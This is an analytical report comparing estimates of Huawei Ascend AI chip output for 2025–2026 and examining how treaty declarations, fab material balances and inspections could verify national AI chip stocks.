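The 2026 forecasts from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ by a factor of at least five, but they nearly agree on how many Ascends Chinese HBM will be enough for. SemiAnalysis estimated 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. Epoch AI assumes less Chinese memory but puts it into the 950DT, which needs four stacks instead of the 910C's eight.

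The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch's estimate come from sources that Patel and colleagues left out or expected to be gone:

- **Slower memory** accounts for the 750,000 950PRs, or about 60% of the difference. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.
- **Foreign HBM left from earlier years** accounts for 430,000. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out around the end of 2025, while Epoch's memory calculation leaves enough for another year of 910Cs.
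- **HBM smuggled in 2026** accounts for 80,000. SemiAnalysis's forecast assumed no smuggling.

Patel and colleagues were therefore answering a narrower question, and their forecast of Chinese HBM may still prove too high. They also drew the broader conclusion that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 without smuggling. That now looks wrong, since Huawei needed to ship only 240,000 more in the second half of 2026 to match IDC's count for 2025. Smuggled memory could have made some of those chips possible, but Epoch attributes far more of them to the 950PR.

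Epoch's 1.5 million chips for 2026 have the combined rated speed of 880,000 H100s, up from 530,000 for 2025. This 66% increase is smaller than the 88% increase in the number of chips because most of the new chips are 950s.

### Agreement between analysts who share sources

Epoch AI took most of its 2025 figure of 800,000 from SemiAnalysis, whose own figure is 805,000. Epoch had three estimates for the 910C, of about 300,000, 350,000 and 653,000. It relied on the highest, from SemiAnalysis, because that firm gave far more detail and knows the industry better. ChinaTalk then used Epoch's data for its own total of 1.25 million Ascends. The similar numbers in these three publications therefore rest largely on one firm's model.

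Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of published estimates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With four estimates and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 1.2. If each estimate is typically wrong by 30%, averaging four reduces the error to 15% if they are independent, but only to 28% if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for Ascend estimates, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

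Two ChinaTalk estimates of China's total computing power agree more meaningfully, because their writers worked separately and used different methods. One added up chips from every source, and the other estimated how much computing China's AI companies need to train and run their models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The first writer's 90% range was 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so such a close match was partly luck. The match is also a weak check on the figure for Huawei's Ascend chips, which make up a quarter of the total. If that figure were 30% too high, the total would be only about 8% too high.

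IDC's figure of 812,000 is the closest thing to an independent check on SemiAnalysis's estimate, though the two firms may talk to the same suppliers.

### Why the intervals can be too narrow

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to convert its chip counts for 2025 into computing power. In this method, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range and decides how likely each value in it is. A computer then picks a random value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's model of smuggling). The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

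One run of Epoch's model might sample 210,000 910Bs at 0.32 of an H100 each and 580,000 910Cs at 0.79 each, which gives 525,000 H100-equivalents. Across all runs, the median is 530,000 and the 90% interval is 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval reflects only the ranges Epoch entered, and Epoch had already decided to follow SemiAnalysis on the number of 910Cs. The table converts other published counts to H100 equivalents using the midpoints of Epoch's speed ranges, which are 0.34 of an H100 for a 910B and 0.78 for a 910C.

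| Chip counts for 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 560,000 |
| IDC: 812,000 chips, if half were 910Cs | 460,000 |
| Bernstein: 350,000 of each | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs, with Epoch's 200,000 910Bs | 300,000 |
| Commerce Department: 200,000, if all were 910Cs | 160,000 |

Bernstein's estimate falls below Epoch's 90% interval, even though it is one of the estimates Epoch set out to combine. If Bernstein's and Bloomberg's counts each had a 15% chance of being right, the bottom of the interval would drop from 450,000 to about 300,000. IDC's later survey makes a low total less likely, but its summary doesn't give the mix of chip models. If the models were split evenly, Huawei's computing power would be right at the bottom of Epoch's range.

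Monte Carlo models also give intervals that are too narrow when they treat related errors as independent. For example, an analyst who is too optimistic about SMIC could easily overestimate its wafer starts, its yield and Huawei's share at once. If a model multiplies four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and by a factor of 2.9 when they all move together.

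New information can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips there. Epoch's model of data centres has a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed is only just inside it. One case can't show that Epoch's intervals are generally too narrow, and Huawei has never disclosed a total that would allow the same test.

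### Who benefits from a high or low figure

US officials have used both low and high figures. Kessler gave the 200,000 figure in response to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and a low number suggested that his department's controls were working. Six months later, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg reported that in making the decision, the administration considered estimates that Huawei's 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Moolenaar quotes the report in a December letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) and asks the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the decision.

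The officials' estimate for 2026 is at least ten times their ceiling for 2025. It resembles SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 5 million 910Cs, which Patel and colleagues calculated by assuming unlimited memory. If the officials were using a similar estimate of logic capacity, they ignored the HBM shortage. Epoch's model gives a total of 430,000 910Cs for the year.

Nvidia benefits when people believe Huawei is strong, because banning Nvidia's chips then seems to do little except give Huawei the market. Advocates of export controls usually prefer low figures, though a high figure can help them if the chips contain smuggled parts. SemiAnalysis published one of the highest totals for 2025 in an article that called for tighter controls on memory.

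Huawei has had incentives both to understate and to overstate its progress in AI chips. In June 2025, while the US government was considering its next steps, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. By autumn 2026, Huawei was telling customers that it outsold Nvidia in China. These interests don't prove that any figure is wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to sources that show their calculations.

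### The dispute over Huawei's scale

Total computing power is the best evidence that supporters of export controls have. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI, using its own count, puts the figure for 2026 below 4%, and at no more than 6% at the edges of its intervals. Huawei would therefore be far behind Nvidia even if the estimated number of Ascends were wrong by a large margin. McGuire also warns that exports of 3 million H200s in a year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's figures, those exports would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

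People who favour selling to China can point out that Huawei has often beaten low expectations. It shipped about four times the official ceiling in 2025, and it raised output in 2026 after SemiAnalysis forecast a fall. According to the Bloomberg report, White House officials also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's comparable system. Moolenaar answers that Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and that its 910C chips contain Taiwanese and Korean parts.

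Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's worldwide output, but IDC's survey puts Huawei not far behind Nvidia within China in the first half of 2026. The worldwide comparison matters more to someone who wants to limit how much frontier AI China can train, while the Chinese market matters more if the goal is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A more accurate count of Ascends would not settle which of these goals is more important.

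There had been no large exports of H200s by mid-2026. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that Chinese companies had bought a small, undisclosed number, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. FDD argues that even a few would help close the quality gap between Chinese and American chips. Huawei is also trying to close that gap. McGuire expected its first chip more powerful than the H200 to be the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027, but Peddie reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters, to about the beginning of 2027.

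## What declarations and factory inspections could add

Analysts made all of these estimates without access to a factory. If China declared its AI chips under an international agreement and admitted inspectors, the inspectors would start with the manufacturers' own figures for wafers, yields and stock. They would then have to check whether those figures were accurate and complete.

Checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking the items it lists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state can easily show inspectors something that exists, but has great difficulty proving that it has nothing else. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared warehouse, but visiting declared warehouses cannot prove that there isn't another one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working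 paper from the think tank RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore separates checks on declared computing from the search for hidden data centres and chips.

### What the treaty proposals would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to prevent the creation of AI much more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility so that the ban could be enforced.

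Eleven Ascend 910Cs would be enough to reach that threshold, because the draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which they exceed together. On speed alone, it would take about 20 to match 16 H100s.

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Each country would then update its register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

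For new chips, monitoring would begin at the fabs that make logic dies and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of HBM, among other features. Inspectors would have to rely on those other features to recognise the Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM.

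The draft treats broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it generally bans the resale of salvaged parts. This matters in China, where workshops already remove HBM from smuggled packages. In a fab, the rule would have to cover individual dies too, because most rejects never reach a packaging plant.

According to a researcher at MIRI, inspectors might install video cameras in the factories, make spot checks and count components at different stages of production to see whether the numbers match. They would also make sure that defective parts were properly disposed of.

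In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) add a registry of production sites and a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage. They think inspecting fabs is highly feasible within a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials and parts, which they expect to take one to three years to develop.

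Harack and colleagues also describe custody records and checks at fabs, but they outline the problem and don't offer a finished proposal. They focus more on whether each chip matches its approved design, because a hidden flaw could defeat later monitoring of how the owner uses the chip.

### A material balance for one fab

Counting components at each stage amounts to a material balance:

opening stock + production and receipts = closing stock + shipments and losses

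The table shows one year at a hypothetical fab and packaging plant that make only the Ascend 910C. A wafer holds 80 dies, the declared die yield is 40%, and the packaging yield is 80%.

| Stage | Opening stock | Added | Passed on | Rejected | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in process | 12,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Dies tested | 0 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
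| Die bank | 200,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Packages | 0 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Finished accelerators | 20,000 | 320,000 | 310,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

In each row, opening stock plus additions equals the sum of the other three columns. Each stage's output also has to be consistent with the next stage's input. The 25,000 finished wafers give 2 million dies, and the 800,000 good dies that leave the die bank go into 400,000 packages, two in each.

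Suppose, however, that the true die yield is 45%. The fab makes 900,000 good dies and records 100,000 of them as rejects. The table still balances, because the dies have only moved from one column to another. Those 100,000 dies could go into 50,000 packages, of which 40,000 would work. Understating the yield by only five percentage points could therefore let the plant make 12.5% more accelerators than it declared.

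The general formula is:

hidden accelerators = dies tested × (true yield − declared yield) × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

In this example, each percentage point of error would leave 8,000 accelerators uncounted. Grunewald's inputs assign 270,000 wafers a year to Huawei's AI chips. At that volume, a five-point error would miss enough dies for about 430,000 accelerators, or roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, though Huawei would still need memory to build them.

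The low yield makes the dies easier to hide. If the fab declared a yield of 90% and the true yield were five points higher, its output would be less than 6% above the declared figure, and half of its 200,000 reported rejects would be good dies. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice that than 100,000 good dies among 1.2 million rejects.

A declaration could also mislead without anyone falsifying it. In the earlier example of partly working dies, 40% were perfect, but 64% were saleable once the maker had switched off defective cores. If the fab declared only perfect dies, it would leave out 480,000 saleable ones, enough for 192,000 working accelerators. The rules would have to specify which grades of die to count.

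### Records that would expose a false yield

If the fab finished the hidden dies as accelerators, it would need more parts and leave other records that conflicted with its declaration:

| Record | Declared yield of 40% | True yield of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies in the test logs | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Rejected dies in storage | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| HBM stacks sent for packaging | 3.2 million | 3.6 million |
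| Interposers used | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| Packages that reach the final test | 400,000 | 450,000 |

Rejected dies may be the best evidence if the fab must keep them until inspectors have counted them. If the fab has already removed the 100,000 good dies it reported as rejects, the store will be 8% short. If they are still there, one in 12 of the stored dies will work, and retesting 35 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. Some dies that the fab rejected honestly would also pass a second test, so inspectors would first need to know how often that happens.

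Test logs contain a result for each die, but the fab controls the computers that store them and could alter them. Inspectors would therefore want copies of the logs as the test machines produce them, and could retest a few wafers to check the logs.

Inspectors could also compare yields across products. Under the simple Poisson formula, though, if the 910C's die yield were 45% rather than 40%, the yield of a Kirin phone processor made on the same line would be only about two percentage points higher. Clustered defects could easily account for a difference that small, so this check would catch only large lies about yield.

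Memory receipts are harder to falsify because they have to match another company's records. The hidden accelerators would need 400,000 extra HBM stacks, which would have to appear in both the memory maker's shipments and the packaging plant's receipts. But if the memory maker was also hiding output, both sets of records could be false and still match. CXMT's reported yield for its newest HBM is only 20% to 30%, so inspectors would have to check its rejects as closely as SMIC's. For the 950PR, inspectors would have to find the extra memory among CXMT's huge sales to phone makers.

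If inspectors could watch only one place, the final test at the packaging plant would probably be the best choice. Every finished accelerator should pass through it, and counting them there doesn't require knowing the die yield. Inspectors there would still miss dies in storage and any packages that another plant assembled.

### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used material balances for decades. It calls the difference between the accounts and the physical inventory "material unaccounted for":

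material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

At plants that process powders and liquids, the difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than those errors could explain. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, but if a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, about 80 kilograms could be missing without inspectors detecting it.

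Chips are easier to account for in this respect because inspectors can count them exactly. If the accounts list 14,000 wafers and the fab has 13,990, ten are missing. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding which dies work.

A treaty would also have to decide how many missing chips matter. Under MIRI's draft, 16 H100-equivalents would be enough to require monitoring. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. According to Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about 12 days to reach the draft's training limit. The 40,000 hidden accelerators in the example, equal to about 32,000 H100s, would take less than nine hours.

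Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A chip inspectorate could start with far fewer sites, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Covering packaging plants, memory factories and SMIC's older processes would raise that number.

Checks at the factory gate would be less effective for chips than they were for missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A standard box of 25 wafers fits in a car and, at a 40% yield, holds enough good dies for 400 Ascend 910C packages. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on counts inside the factory.

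### Reconstructing past output

Inspectors in the example knew the opening stock, but at a real fab they would arrive after years of unmonitored production. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to be easier to track than existing ones, because millions of chips are already in use with no central record, as far as they know, of their locations.

South Africa shows how inspectors can reconstruct production they never saw. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then declared its nuclear material but did not reveal the weapons programme until March 1993.

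The IAEA had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. Inspectors studied years of operating records from the country's pilot enrichment plant and compared the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. The figures did not match at first, but after more work on the records, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

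Inspectors could try the same approach with SMIC's records of wafer starts, test results and deliveries, but they would face several problems that they did not have in South Africa:

- **Waste.** Enrichment separates uranium without destroying it, so the amount in the waste helps to show how much product the plant made. A fab's past yield depends on how many dies failed, and the fab may have thrown those dies away.
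- **Motive.** South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it. China would still be making AI chips and might want to keep some in reserve.
- **Scale.** The South African inquiry centred on a few plants and a small amount of uranium. China has more than a million accelerators, spread across many owners.

Physical traces would also help less than they do with reactors. Neutrons alter the impurities in a reactor's graphite, so scientists can sample it years later to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. The closest equivalent in a fab may be the wear on its machines. The laser in a lithography scanner needs new parts after a certain number of pulses, so service records could give a rough total of exposures, but not how many were for AI chips.

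The oldest Ascends may be the easiest to count retrospectively because many of their parts came from abroad. TSMC should know how many dies it delivered to Sophgo, the company suspected of passing them to Huawei, and Samsung should know how much HBM it shipped to China. With those figures, inspectors could estimate limits on how many Ascends Huawei could have made in 2024 and 2025 without relying on Chinese records. They would have no comparable foreign record for chips made with SMIC's dies and CXMT's memory.

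China could preserve the evidence now without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues discuss arrangements in which a state commits to a set of data and lets others check it later. For example, SMIC could publish a short digital fingerprint of each day's test logs. The fingerprint would not reveal the yield, but if SMIC later altered the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint. This would not prove that the original logs were genuine, but SMIC would have had to falsify them before it knew what inspectors would ask.

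### How much would remain uncertain

Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output from 2024 to 2026 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors could reconstruct that total only to within 30%, their count could be off by nearly 500,000.

Better monitoring of new chips would not remove the uncertainty about chips already made. Suppose Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents a year from 2027 and inspectors counted them to within 2%. After three years, the total, including earlier chips, would be 4.6 million, with up to 540,000 in doubt. The uncertainty would have fallen from 30% of the total to 12%, but almost all of it would still come from the years before inspections began. Each extra year without inspectors would add about 260,000 H100-equivalents to the uncertainty, assuming Huawei's 2026 output and the same 30% error.

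Estimates of how many chips a treaty would miss are in the same range. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows the real number. Some owners might hide chips before the treaty took effect, and others might pool gaming processors. The researcher expects the number to fall as chips break, but has found no good estimates of how long that takes.

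In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also studied Chinese lithography, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. One version of the scenario assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million.

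The three figures are similar mostly by coincidence. The 480,000 is the uncertainty in one company's past output, and possibly none of those chips have been hidden. MIRI's range is a guess about what would escape monitoring after a worldwide search. The figure in *Plan A* is an assumption about a single secret project in 2029. But the comparison shows that an error in counting Ascends could be as large as the hidden stocks that treaty designers worry about.

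The covert project in *Plan A* would have about 0.25% of the world's AI computing power. *Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Astral Codex Ten's blog summary, *Introducing Plan A*, reports the Plan A group's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and governments could find the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those records would be little help in tracing Ascend chips with dies made by SMIC.

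The remaining 1.5% leaves little room for errors in Huawei's total. Epoch estimates that Huawei had made about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a 30% error in that figure would be 210,000. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch puts the output of all the leading chip designers at about 20 million, so the error for Huawei alone would be about 1% of the world total. Inspectors could still find many of those chips in data centres, but they would not know when they had found them all.

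Smuggled chips could leave an even larger gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of them. Because Nvidia knows how many chips it made, inspectors could work out how many were missing even if they could not find them. To do the same for Ascends, they would first have to establish how many were made.

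Hidden chips would also need data centres to run in. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. An owner of 500,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 50 sites to keep each one below that size, and every site would need its own power supply and staff. Chips in storage would not show these signs, but they would not be training any models.

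### Signs of an undeclared fab

An undeclared fab is more worrying than a hidden stock of chips because it could keep making more. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very hard to build a secret chip supply chain, and suggest looking for one with satellites, spies, whistleblowers and interviews. They also propose tracking EUV lithography machines, but that would not reveal a fab like SMIC's, which doesn't use them.

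Inspectors would need to combine satellite images and equipment records with evidence of what a suspect site consumes. A large fab runs day and night and uses a lot of electricity, very pure water and special gases. It also needs regular deliveries of blank wafers and light-sensitive resist, and a new set of masks for each chip design. It would be hard to explain why a building registered as a warehouse had all of these.

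A small fab would be harder to detect than a large one, but it could still make enough chips to matter. At 1,000 wafers a month and a 40% yield, it could supply dies for about 150,000 working 910Cs a year. A packaging plant would need roughly 1.5 million HBM stacks to finish them. That is slightly more than CXMT supplied for all Ascend chips in 2026, as implied by Epoch's estimate. Inspectors might therefore discover the fab through missing HBM stacks before they noticed its building. They could not use this method if the fab made dies for the 950PR.

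Secret production is also limited by how much money and how many skilled workers a country has. Harack and colleagues concede that secret production would make a count of known chips misleading, but they argue that the more money and people a country puts into declared factories, the less it has left for hidden ones. Inspectors could compare the engineers and machines at declared sites with those the country is known to have. For China, the first test would be whether its declaration included the fabs that Patel and colleagues linked to Huawei.

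A declared fab could also make AI dies on a line registered for phone chips. Inspectors should be able to spot this, because a 910C die is almost five times the size of a Kirin 9020 die and the pattern is visible on the wafer. If 5% of the wafers on the line carried AI dies, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would have to choose the wafers themselves, without warning the fab.

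People may be the most likely source of a leak. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 1,000 workers knew that a fab was illegal and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report would be 63% in the first year and 95% within three. The number of workers and the 0.1% chance are only illustrative, and fear of punishment could keep all of them silent.

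Inspectors who received a tip would then need to visit the site. MIRI's draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspect sites, but only if a council approves them by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so it seems either country could block a visit to its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat such a refusal as a violation. Other countries would then know that something was wrong, but not how many chips were involved.

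### Would states let inspectors in?

Governments have rarely accepted strict limits on technology they considered vital, and Harack and colleagues found that past agreements on such technology were very limited in ambition. Giving inspectors the access they need can also expose military or commercial secrets, and chipmakers are extremely protective of theirs.

The conflict would be especially sharp for SMIC. A material balance requires the yield, the number of wafers and the customers for each product, which SMIC stopped publishing or never published. American officials could use the same information to make export controls more effective. As long as the United States tries to limit China's chip production, China has a strong reason to keep American inspectors out of its fabs.

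Limiting the information inspectors could take out of the fab might help. For example, they could check the balance on a computer inside the fab and report only whether the totals matched. But with only a yes-or-no answer, other governments could not look for false yield figures that keep the totals matching, so the inspectors would also need permission to retest rejects and compare records from different companies.

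Access would have to be mutual, too. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so China would want to inspect the company's fabs in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips, though China might object if it treated Taiwan as a separate party.

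Some critics of *Plan A* see registration and inspection as the start of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates factories that make addictive medicines in much the same way, with little effect on anyone else. The comparison may reassure people who worry about their own laptops, but it is little help in predicting whether China would open its factories to a rival, because American drug companies answer only to their own government.

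The MIRI researcher admits that there is no political will for invasive inspections today, and expects it to appear only if world leaders become much more afraid of AI. By then the stock of unmonitored chips could be far larger. Preserving test logs and rejected dies would be a much smaller commitment, and SMIC could start before any government agrees to inspections.
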